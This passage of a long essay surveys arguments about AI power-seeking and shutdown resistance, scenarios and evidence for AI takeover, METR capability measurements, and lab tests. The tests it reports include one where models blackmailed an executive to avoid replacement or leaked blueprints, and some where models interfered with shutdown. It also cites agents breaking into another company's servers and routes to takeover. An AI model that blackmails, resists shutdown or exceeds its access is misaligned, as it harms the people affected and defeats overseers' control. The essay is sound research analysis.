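which is 75% for k = 3 and 90% for k = 9. Nobody gave the agent a liking for options or a fear of shutdown. The second door usually wins because there are more things behind it that the agent might happen to want.

The theorem starts with any reward function, with no need for random draws, and considers all the ways of reassigning its rewards to different states. With k = 3 and four different rewards, there are 24 arrangements. The highest reward is behind the first door in 6 of them and behind the second in 18, which again gives 75%. Turner and colleagues prove that, under certain symmetry conditions, the choice that leads to more final states is optimal for most such rearrangements. In Pac-Man, for example, being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of possibilities open. Staying alive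 is therefore optimal for most reward functions, even though most of them have nothing to do with the game's usual score.

Optimal agents don't always seek power, even when "power" means being able to do well, so power-seeking does not follow trivially from the definition. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can move to a position from which it can reach three final states, or to one from which it can reach only two of those three. If each final state's reward is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the first position has a power of 3/4 and the second 2/3. But moving to the first position is optimal only a third of the time, because it is a detour unless the agent most wants the final state that can't be reached from the second.

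### What the theorem leaves unproved

Turner and colleagues state that they have not proved that superintelligent agents would seek power. Their agents follow optimal policies and always know which state they are in, whereas real systems usually have incomplete information and rarely behave optimally. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) removes part of this limitation by extending the result to many other ways of making decisions, as long as changing some parameter can redirect the system from one outcome to another.

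A bigger problem is that developers do not pick goals at random. If they gave the highest reward for stopping on request, and the system learned exactly that goal, the second door would never be optimal, whatever the value of k. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage power-seeking.

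Thorstad illustrates this point with an example. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. He could also blackmail or murder her, and most ways of shuffling the values he places on these four outcomes would make him a criminal. But that does not mean he is law-abiding by luck. Adding more crimes to the list would hardly raise the chance that he commits one, because his behaviour depends on how he came by his values. Similarly, we can learn little from the number of reward functions that favour avoiding shutdown until we know how training selects among them.

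His "Dreamland" example is an even stronger objection to counting states. It replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, where the agent does things like count sheep and which it can never leave. If there are 97 such states and three final states elsewhere, the calculation used for the two doors gives a 97% chance that the agent prefers Dreamland. Developers could then make almost any agent safe by adding enough harmless states. The natural reply is that a sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same. But then the number of states doesn't predict what the agent will do, and the original argument about shutdown relied on that number.

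The theorem suggests that power-seeking needs no special explanation, because many goals would favour it. But it does not establish how likely a trained system is to have such a goal. Keeping options open is also very different from disempowering humanity. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents who give enough weight to the future would tend to gather resources at the expense of others. Thorstad notes that getting rid of people might even reduce a machine's options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

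### Why useful does not mean pursued

In his 2012 definition, Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because those things would help with a wide range of goals. Thorstad and Gallow both reject this inference. Gallow says he would find a billion dollars useful but is not at all likely to try to become a billionaire, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. Thorstad says he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He argues that the argument ends in catastrophe only if machines want power so much, and care so little about the consequences, that they would accept permanently disempowering humanity to get it.

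Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state seeking power will not necessarily obliterate its competitors, since it may care at least modestly about the people who live in them. This is reassuring only if machines care about people too. States also usually face rivals that can hit back, so their restraint is weak evidence of how a machine without rivals would behave.

Gallow tests how much follows from assuming that a superintelligence's desires are random. He calls the machine Sia and assumes that she is perfectly rational. In a one-off choice between two actions, random desires are equally likely to favour either, so there is no general tendency towards seizing resources. With more options or a series of choices, he finds three biases. Sia is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, to preserve her current desires, and to make choices that give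 her more choices later. For example, if she is offered a different prize each day for many days and can either take it or wait, she will probably wait, because today's prize is unlikely to be her favourite. This third bias is close to what Turner and colleagues found.

But a bias towards having more choices does not always favour survival. Gallow imagines offering Sia a choice between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. She is more likely to play, because more of her possible plans begin with playing. The case is artificial, since in real life staying alive usually leaves more choices open than risking death, but it shows that the conclusion depends on the details of the decision. Gallow's main complaint about armchair arguments is that they overlook these details.

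Gallow considers preserving one's desires the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. It matters for safety because a machine that wanted to keep its goals would resist correction. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a paper in *Philosophical Studies*, argues that rationality does not require even goal preservation, because an agent that has given up a goal is no longer failing to pursue anything it wants. Gallow's calculation concerns the moment before the change, when Sia still has her old desires and can foresee that her future self will act against them. That moment seems more relevant for predicting whether a machine would let its developers retrain it.

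### The case for expecting it anyway

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) give the most direct recent defence in *Misalignment or misuse?*. They assume a misaligned system that is better than people at virtually all intellectual work and able to dominate humanity, and ask whether it would have a good enough reason to do so.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider an objection from Nathaniel Sharadin. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, he argues that we need an account of what it means to promote a goal before we can say that power promotes most goals. On the best account, as they summarize his view, extreme power is not generally better for a goal than moderate power. Extreme power also has drawbacks, and a more specialized method may work better. Gallow's example of a machine whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible illustrates this,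 since building an empire first would delay the delivery.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that disempowering humanity would take little effort for a sufficiently superior system and would benefit it greatly, because nobody could then interfere. A system that could do many things at once could gather power while still doing an assigned task, such as delivering milk. They put most weight on open-ended goals. A goal like "maximize pleasure" has no limit in time or space, so more power always helps, whereas "have fun tonight" needs little power. They expect developers to have strong incentives to build systems with open-ended goals.

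Gallow argues that the claim that a machine would lose little by disempowering people already assumes something about its desires, because a loss is something the machine does not want. If it cared about people even slightly, disempowering them would be a loss to it, however easy it was. The point about open-ended goals is harder to dismiss, because running a company at a profit is an open-ended goal and people plainly want machines that can do it. Much then depends on whether such a system would also have other goals that hold it back.

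Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also discuss the objection that real systems may not maximize anything. Reinforcement learning might instead produce competing habits, each triggered by particular circumstances, as much of human behaviour seems to be. They reply that a system capable of every kind of intellectual work would surely be able to plan, and a planner would notice that power is useful. Even a system without plans could seek power out of habit if training had rewarded it. They add that many people would plausibly take control of humanity if they could do so securely. Thorstad thinks most normal people find world domination rather unappealing. Neither side offers evidence about how common the wish is, although history suggests that even a small minority who hold it can do harm.

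The two sides disagree most about how badly misaligned a capable system is likely to be. A machine that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but hardly dangerous. The dangerous cases are more like Russell's example of a superintelligence that, asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible, gives everyone tumours to run more trials. Thorstad put this example to GPT-4o, an older language model, which replied that it would not do this because it would aim to save lives without causing unnecessary harm. He concludes that systems trained on vast amounts of human text are unlikely to misread instructions so crudely.

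Thorstad is probably right that the machines would understand the instruction. But Toby Ord worried about machines that know what people want and do something else, and a model's account of what it would do is weak evidence of what it will do. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers, for example, could presumably have explained why nobody wanted them to. Thorstad's stronger point is that no known example comes close to the degree of misalignment a catastrophe would require. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung claim only that their argument is credible, and say that establishing it would take extensive empirical evidence.

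### How much power, and over whom

Tarsney's view falls between the two camps. He defines an agent's power by the range of outcomes it can bring about, including gambles such as a 70% chance of one outcome and a 30% chance of another. A position that offers every gamble another position does, plus some extra ones, is at least as good for every goal and better for some, so an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to pick it. Tarsney calls this a "non-trivial grain of truth" in the idea that power is useful for most goals.

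Real choices are rarely so clear-cut. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that wants only to avoid one outcome does better in the first position, where it is certain to succeed, than in the second, where its chance is 5/6. An agent that wants only one outcome does better in the second position, where its chance is 1/2 instead of 1/3. Neither position gives more power in a sense that would predict which one an agent with unknown goals would choose. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict such choices.

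The difficulty largely disappears if an agent can get absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. No position is better for achieving any goal. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive, unless the agent expects to do very well without it or to lose a lot by trying. So whether machines would seek control depends partly on whether they could get it. In a world of many strong competitors, where a bid for power is risky and rules out other good things, Tarsney thinks the theory may be little help in predicting what machines would do.

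Seeking power also does not have to mean taking it from anyone. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each willing to accept whatever toppings another suggests. Each friend then has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody has lost any. Agents compete for power when they want different things and will not give way, so the argument depends on misaligned goals. Tarsney does not defend the claim that alignment will be hard, and he says he is unsure how much weight the whole argument deserves. But he points out that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would tend to seek power would be more than enough reason to worry.

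### Resisting shutdown

Much of this would matter less if people could always switch off a misbehaving system, but the instrumental argument implies that a system might resist. Some models have resisted shutdown in laboratory tests, but the theoretical question is whether to expect resistance in general, and especially when a system is about to cause a catastrophe.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a theorem about agents that can influence whether someone presses their off switch. If an agent prefers the outcome it expects if the switch stays unpressed, it will try to prevent the pressing. If it prefers the outcome it expects if the switch is pressed, it will press the switch itself. The proof assumes, among other things, that the agent judges interfering with the switch only by its results.

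Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that Thornley's proof leaves out what happens when a person asks the agent to stop. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. A request to stop is evidence that carrying on would do harm, which matters to any agent that cares about harm. An agent that respects people's wishes will also mind disobeying them, contrary to Thornley's assumption. Thornley argues that it would be hard to build agents that always do what people want. Thorstad replies that a dog that sometimes disobeys is still a long way from one that eats its owner. This is a fair criticism of the proof, but dogs may be a poor guide to machines because people have bred them for thousands of years to live with humans.

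Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar of Google DeepMind assume that an agent learns a reward function that gives the best possible behaviour in every situation met in training, and that all such functions are equally likely. Training therefore gives no information about rewards in new situations. For any function that favours shutdown in a new situation, another fits the training equally well but swaps the reward for shutdown with the reward for some other state that the agent can keep returning to. When there are many such states, the agent is very unlikely to accept shutdown, as in the example of the two doors.

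This improves on the original theorem because it no longer treats goals as random from the start. But the assumption of equal likelihood is still far too strong. As Thorstad says, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one, even if it has never met an albino snake. Modern systems do generalize, though imperfectly, as when the maze agent wrongly learned to go to the corner instead of the cheese. Krakovna and Kramar's result requires evidence about how systems generalize when someone asks them to stop. Thorstad agrees that it would be sensible to give them ample experience of shutdown requests during training.

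As a remedy, Thornley proposes building agents that have no preference between longer and shorter lives. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents this way in a small grid world, where an agent collects coins and can press a button to make the game last longer. The agents learned to choose between short and long games more or less at random and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in whichever they got. Thorstad objects that this makes them less useful. In one example, an ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins, while a neutral agent often chooses a short game and misses one. The loss grows with the number of coins that can be collected only in a long game. Developers would have to decide whether the reduced risk of resistance justified making agents less useful, and the answer would depend on how likely resistance was to begin with.

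## Whether machines could take control

An AI system that tried to take control would need to obtain power that people now hold and stop them from shutting it down in the meantime. To keep running afterwards, it would need electricity, working chips and someone or something to do repairs. Researchers describe two broad ways AI systems could end up in control. In one, they overtake people within months and then seize control. In the other, they don't have to seize anything, because people hand over work and decisions for years until they have little influence left.

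### A sudden takeover

The best-known account of the fast route is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published with four colleagues in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which trains AI systems mainly to do AI research. The systems write code, run experiments and help to train their successors, so each generation takes less time to develop than the one before. This is the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good described, and in the scenario it takes AI from fully automated programming to superintelligence during 2027.

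One of the systems, Agent-4, picked up aims of its own in training, and it designs its successor to serve those aims instead of OpenBrain's. The company's researchers find evidence of this, but in one of the two endings the company carries on anyway because a Chinese competitor is only months behind. The successor makes itself indispensable to the company and the government, makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart and gets people to build factories full of robots. In 2030, when it no longer needs people, it kills them with biological weapons. In the other ending, OpenBrain goes back to a safer design and some humans stay in charge.

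In this story, only the research advances suddenly. The machines kill people more than two years after becoming superintelligent, and in the meantime people willingly give them what they need. Even in a scenario that many readers found absurdly fast, the machines depend on human cooperation for a long time.

### Losing influence without a revolt

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that economies and governments have served people tolerably well partly because they could not function without them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse to cooperate. If AI systems did most of this work, companies and governments would be under less pressure to serve people. The paper compares this to states that live on oil revenue and so have less reason to keep their taxpayers happy.

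Each step towards machines taking control could look sensible. A company that replaces a manager with a cheaper and better AI system does well, and a competitor that refuses loses customers. Companies that profit from AI then lobby for laws that favour it, and the politicians who write those laws ask AI systems for advice. People might still vote, but their governments would need them for little else.

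This account involves no revolt, since every system could do exactly what its owner asks. *With Folded Hands* is the closest of the famous stories, but Williamson's robots deliberately take over people's decisions to carry out their directive, whereas here nobody has a plan. *The AI Risk Spectrum* classes such dangers as "systemic" for this reason and includes among them enfeeblement, in which people come to rely on AI for thinking they used to do themselves. Any estimate that starts with the probability that machines would seek control therefore leaves out the gradual route, which even someone certain that they never would has reason to worry about.

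The argument is weak where it claims that people could not reverse the process. Voters who lost their jobs might restrict AI long before they lost the power to do so. Governments also court pensioners, who mostly do no paid work, because they vote. But this is only partly reassuring, because pensioners live in countries that still need most of their other inhabitants.

### How long a task AI can finish

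Both routes require AI systems that can do much more than answer questions. The most widely cited measure of this comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and times them on most of the tasks. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. From the results, METR fits a curve, which one can write as

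$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{b}}$$

Here p is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, and b determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the time horizon.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work by itself. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. Success also varies more from task to task than the smooth curve suggests. GPT-5, an older model, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

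Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The best public models reached 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about one hour.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. A reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), which used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that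 take two minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains, so part of the early growth was less impressive than it looked. However, the best models are now well past 30 minutes, and the trend has not slowed.

### Research that speeds itself up

*AI 2027* depends on AI systems accelerating AI research, and METR has looked directly for this acceleration at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. A small METR team spent 11 weeks studying internal data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice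 as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

That doubling is uncertain. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) infers from the redactions that the full case is stronger than the public one. That may be right, but METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

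If the doubling is real, AI must be helping the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material. Better models come from more computing power as well as from better methods, and AI has mainly sped up the methods. For overall progress to double, progress on methods has to go perhaps two to three times as fast. But finding better methods requires experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, then research output R depends on labour L and computing power for experiments C as

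$$R=L^{1/2}\,C^{1/2}$$

With C fixed, doubling R takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra raises the nine to about ten because faster research uses up the easiest discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. The two figures are close, but people judge their own productivity poorly, and the equal weighting of labour and C is an assumption.

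The finding changed some forecasts. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress on measurable quantities was at about 65% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario. By July the preliminary figure was 75%. After METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that the acceleration from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. They now all expect that, unless companies deliberately slow down, AI will probably be good enough in 2027 that a company would rather give up all its human researchers than its AI.

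Faster research need not lead to an intelligence explosion, however. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separates the question of when AI will fully automate AI research from the question of whether progress would then keep accelerating. Progress would keep accelerating only if better AI provided more research labour, that labour produced more research, and that research produced better AI, with large enough gains in each cycle to offset ideas getting harder to find. Davidson thinks the recent speed-up rules out the view that a shortage of computing power would block any large gain from extra labour. But computing power could still become a bottleneck later, and Davidson considers an intelligence explosion far from inevitable.

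The assessment also does not imply that present systems could take over. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low.

### From software to power

METR's tasks are mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security. Each is self-contained, with clear instructions and usually a result that a computer can check, and nobody tries to stop the agent. A system trying to take control would face people who noticed and changed their plans, and it could not practise on hundreds of similar worlds first. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check automatically, which makes reinforcement learning easy to apply. Political strategies are much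 harder to check automatically, so it is harder to train a system to devise them this way.

AI systems also do worse where success depends on judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes two tests of this from METR's November update. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

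Results from inside the AI companies are similarly uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours but fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data from OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's for the same models. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

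This gap is a strong reason not to read 27 hours as a description of ordinary work, though it may make the models look weaker than they are. If more than a fifth of the jobs researchers give an agent are impossible, no system can complete 80% of them. Naam answers this objection and others in an addendum. Either way, the companies' data are much closer than METR's tasks to the work a system would face outside a test.

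The time horizon also leaves out some advantages that machines have. METR does not count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could divide them up. That is sensible when measuring difficulty, but a system that can run thousands of copies of itself could do an enormous amount of this work, including searching for weaknesses in other people's computers. OpenAI's agents have already broken into another company's servers, so the software results do carry over for this one ability, though taking over a country would require many others.

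### Power, chips and repairs

Samuel Butler imagined machines that treated people kindly because they needed people to feed and repair them. Today's machines depend on people at least as much. Modern chips come from a small number of highly specialized factories, which rely on suppliers in many countries. People run the power stations and replace the parts that fail in data centres. A system that killed those people too early would soon stop working. Intelligence would not quickly end this dependence. Sceptics cited by Rendall and colleagues argue that even the most brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production, so a system with a perfect design for a robot would still have to wait for someone to build it.

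Machines' dependence on people for maintenance makes a sudden extermination much less plausible, but it does less to rule out control. Kings ruled farmers even though they depended on them for food. A system with enough money or leverage over a government could get people to maintain it, and many of them might not know they were working for it. In *AI 2027*, the machines get around their dependence by having people build robots that replace human workers. Building the robots takes time, but the delay helps only if people are watching and willing to act.

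Shutting the systems down also becomes more disruptive as people rely on them more. Kevin Warwick gave the example of a defence network that no country would dare to turn off, and the same could be true of an AI system that ran a power grid. Under gradual disempowerment, people would still be able to turn the systems off, but they would depend on them too much to do so.

### Rivals, defenders and mistakes

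Alex Andrew objected to Warwick that people would fight back with the help of loyal machines. His objection has become more relevant now that several companies have models of similar ability. Defenders can use AI to find security flaws in their software before an attacker does, and AI systems can watch other AI systems for suspicious behaviour. The presence of several similar models would also discourage a bid for power if Christian Tarsney is right that strong competitors make one less attractive.

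There are two reasons not to rely too much on loyal AI systems to stop a rogue one. First, Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's point that AI companies have unreleased models more powerful than the public ones, and run them with vastly more computing power than anyone else can. A rogue system inside a leading company might therefore face defenders with weaker machines. Second, the loyal systems may not stay loyal. Copies of one model would probably share its faults, and in *AI 2027* the American and Chinese systems find it easier to deal with each other than to fight for their owners. That scenario is fiction, but it describes a failure that adding more AI systems would not fix.

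A would-be usurper would also have to avoid mistakes, and AI systems still make errors on tasks that people find easy. Suppose a plan has 100 steps, all of which have to succeed, and the system gets each one right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole plan works is

$$0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$$

If a plan had 100 steps that all had to succeed, an AI agent with a 90% chance of success at each step would complete it about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99.9% per step, it would complete the plan about 90% of the time. Unreliability therefore protects very well at present levels, but it would protect poorly if the error rate kept falling. There is no good estimate of how close AI agents are to 99% reliability, because METR does not report time horizons at that success rate. Measuring them would take many more tasks, including very short ones.

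The calculation also overestimates the defenders' chances, because it assumes that a single mistake ends the attempt. An agent that fails to guess a password can try again, and a program crash that nobody notices does it little harm. A failed attempt to bribe an official is more likely to expose it. A mistake protects people only if somebody notices it and takes it seriously, so this protection depends as much on human vigilance as on machine ability.

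### AI as normal technology

The most developed case against a takeover of either kind is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect AI to transform society, but over decades, because inventing a method, turning it into useful products and getting people to reorganize their work around those products are separate processes, and each can only go so fast. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners had redesigned the buildings and the work, which took about forty years. Adoption is slower still where errors can kill, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that is good.

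They also distinguish capability from power. However capable an AI system is, people decide what it can access, and they can limit that access as they already do for employees and software, for example with audits and with permissions that cover only the task at hand. A system would have to prove reliable in many minor roles before anyone trusted it with an important one. In their view, a machine that followed its goal literally enough to cause a catastrophe would fail long before it ran anything important. They also doubt that AI will greatly outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests, both of which would help a machine take control.

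Believers in a fast takeover can reply that an intelligence explosion would happen inside an AI company, which would not have to wait for hospitals or ministries to adopt anything. AI companies are the most willing users of their own products. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI says that its researchers use coding agents throughout the day and that it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern". METR's finding at Anthropic supports the same view. OpenAI adds that research has many potential bottlenecks and that people still set the priorities, so Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limits still apply inside the laboratories, though they look weaker there than they did in 2025. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised by the models' poor results on METR's open-ended tasks.

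The distinction between capability and power is also incomplete, because it assumes that a system has only the access people give it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face took access that nobody had given them. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that this was a failure of ordinary security, which they recommend improving. The disagreement is then about whether defences will improve as fast as the systems they must contain.

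Competition may also make institutions less cautious about automation. Rendall and colleagues note that the Soviet Union's "Dead Hand" system partly automated the decision to launch its nuclear missiles, and they suggest that automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Institutions that are slow to adopt a tool when it merely saves money can move much faster when they fear that an enemy will get it first.

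Slow adoption is a weaker argument against gradual disempowerment, because gradual disempowerment happens through adoption. A change that takes forty years gives people more time to respond, but the outcome can be the same. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that more of people's work will be supervising AI systems, as people moved from manual labour to running machines. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that supervision costs money, so a company that does without it can undercut one that pays for it. Laws requiring supervision everywhere could remove that advantage, if voters and governments still had the power to enforce them.

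In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint article with Kokotajlo and several of his colleagues. The two sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built a system able to match people at essentially everything, and that such a system, if it arrived soon, would not be normal. They disagreed about how soon it might arrive. Since then, evidence from inside AI companies has increasingly supported Kokotajlo's view on the speed of research. His scenario also has to overcome the limits on factories and governments, which remain almost untested.

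## What laboratory tests of AI models have found

The theory of instrumental goals predicts that a system with a task will sometimes resist when someone tries to switch it off. Two groups tested this on existing models in 2025, and both saw models resist. Most of the argument since then has been about why the models resisted.

### The blackmail experiment

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) placed a model in a fictional company, Summit Bridge, as "Alex", an agent that could read the company's emails and send its own without anyone's approval. In most versions, its instructions included a goal, such as serving American interests. The emails showed that a new executive, Kyle Johnson, would wipe the model at 5 p.m. that day and replace it with a system that had a more global outlook. They also showed that Johnson, who was married, was having an affair.

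In the first demonstration, Claude Sonnet 3.6 read the emails, listed its options and sent Johnson a veiled threat to expose the affair, though nobody had told it to threaten anyone. The researchers then ran a text version of the situation 100 times on each of 16 models from several developers. Twelve of the models blackmailed Johnson in more than half their runs.

The model faced replacement, and its goal conflicted with the company's new direction. Either could have motivated its behavior, so the researchers tested each alone. In the threat-only version, the model had no special goal, and the emails said that its replacement had the same priorities and simply performed better. In the conflict-only version, the emails guaranteed that the model would stay in place. This version tested whether the model would leak a military contractor's confidential blueprints to a rival firm that shared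 its goal.

| Model | Blackmail, threat and conflict | Blackmail, threat only | Leak, conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

With neither a threat nor a conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, and Llama 4 Maverick leaked documents in only one run. So the models did not just use any secret they found. The last column measures a different act from the other two, so the table does not show whether threats or conflicts have the stronger effect. The models also differed from one another. GPT-4.1 blackmailed Johnson only when it had a goal to defend, while having one made little difference to whether Claude Opus 4 did.

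The threat-only result is the hardest to explain, because the instrumental argument implies that a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has no reason to resist a replacement that would fetch it equally well. Some models wrote in their reasoning that self-preservation was critical. Others doubted that the new system really had the same priorities, or argued that because they had served the company well, removing them must be bad for it. Anthropic suspects a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning and suspicion of the set-up. The models may also have been reproducing a kind of story found in their training data.

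Instructions reduced harmful behavior but did not eliminate it. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage, its blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%. A similar ban on disclosing confidential information reduced leaking from 96% to 75%. Opus 4's leaking rate also varied across eight goals, from 2% when its goal was to put ethical principles first to 84% for another goal. In a deliberately far-fetched version of the test, seven of ten models usually chose an action that would have led to the executive's death.

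These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the researchers kept rewriting the prompts to make Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4 more likely to misbehave. They implied that honest persuasion had already failed and that nobody senior was reachable, which left the model to choose between harm and failure. They also put the affair and the shutdown close together in a short set of emails, which may have suggested that the model was supposed to connect them. Still, Gemini and DeepSeek also blackmailed Johnson at high rates, even though nobody had adjusted the prompts to make those models misbehave.

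### Tests of shutdown

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, used a much simpler set-up in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (July 2025). A model worked through some easy maths problems and, partway through, received a notice that its computer was going to shut down. In 79 of 100 runs, OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in order to finish the problems.

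Palisade had not told o3 to allow the shutdown, so it added that instruction. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro then complied every time, but three OpenAI models still interfered in some runs. Grok 3 and two Claude 4 models never resisted, with or without the instruction. Clearer wording reduced resistance but did not always end it. OpenAI's codex-mini interfered in 47% of runs even when told to allow shutdown with the task unfinished.

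Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade later extended the test to 13 models. According to Thorstad, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Adding an instruction to comply cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction was worded to give allowing shutdown priority over any other instruction. Thorstad concludes that the problem lies largely with one model out of 13, which is fair for the runs with an instruction. Without one, the three most capable models nearly always resisted, and people who set up agents will not always remember to include one.

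Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind reran Palisade's test in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (2025) and reached a more reassuring conclusion. In their version, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to hand in all its answers at the end, so a shutdown partway through would waste its work. They were stricter than Palisade and counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, even if the model only looked around briefly before complying. Gemini passed in only 7% of 1,000 runs. When they told it in the instructions that a shutdown might come and that it must comply, it passed in 84%. When they also told it that shutdown took priority over the maths and explained how to comply, it passed in all 1,000.

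The researchers then tried to provoke a survival instinct by telling Gemini that the shutdown would wipe it and a newer model would replace it. Gemini still complied every time, as did o3 and o4-mini in 500 runs each. Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the original instructions set two tasks without ranking them, and that the models were trying to do what they thought the user wanted. They consider this evidence of a real risk of accidents rather than of models with their own agenda.

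Palisade had found, in seeming contrast, that all the models it tested resisted shutdown substantially more often when warned that they would never run again. The two results are compatible if the models have at most a mild preference for survival that affects their behavior only when instructions are ambiguous. A commenter on Palisade's post suggested instead that models may act as if a hidden grader were about to score them, because reinforcement learning rewards them for finishing tasks. When the commenter rewrote the prompt so that accepting shutdown would earn the points, the warning made no appreciable difference.

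### The comparison with talking apes

The most thorough criticism of this research comes from a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare the research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. They say they want better evidence because they take the risks seriously.

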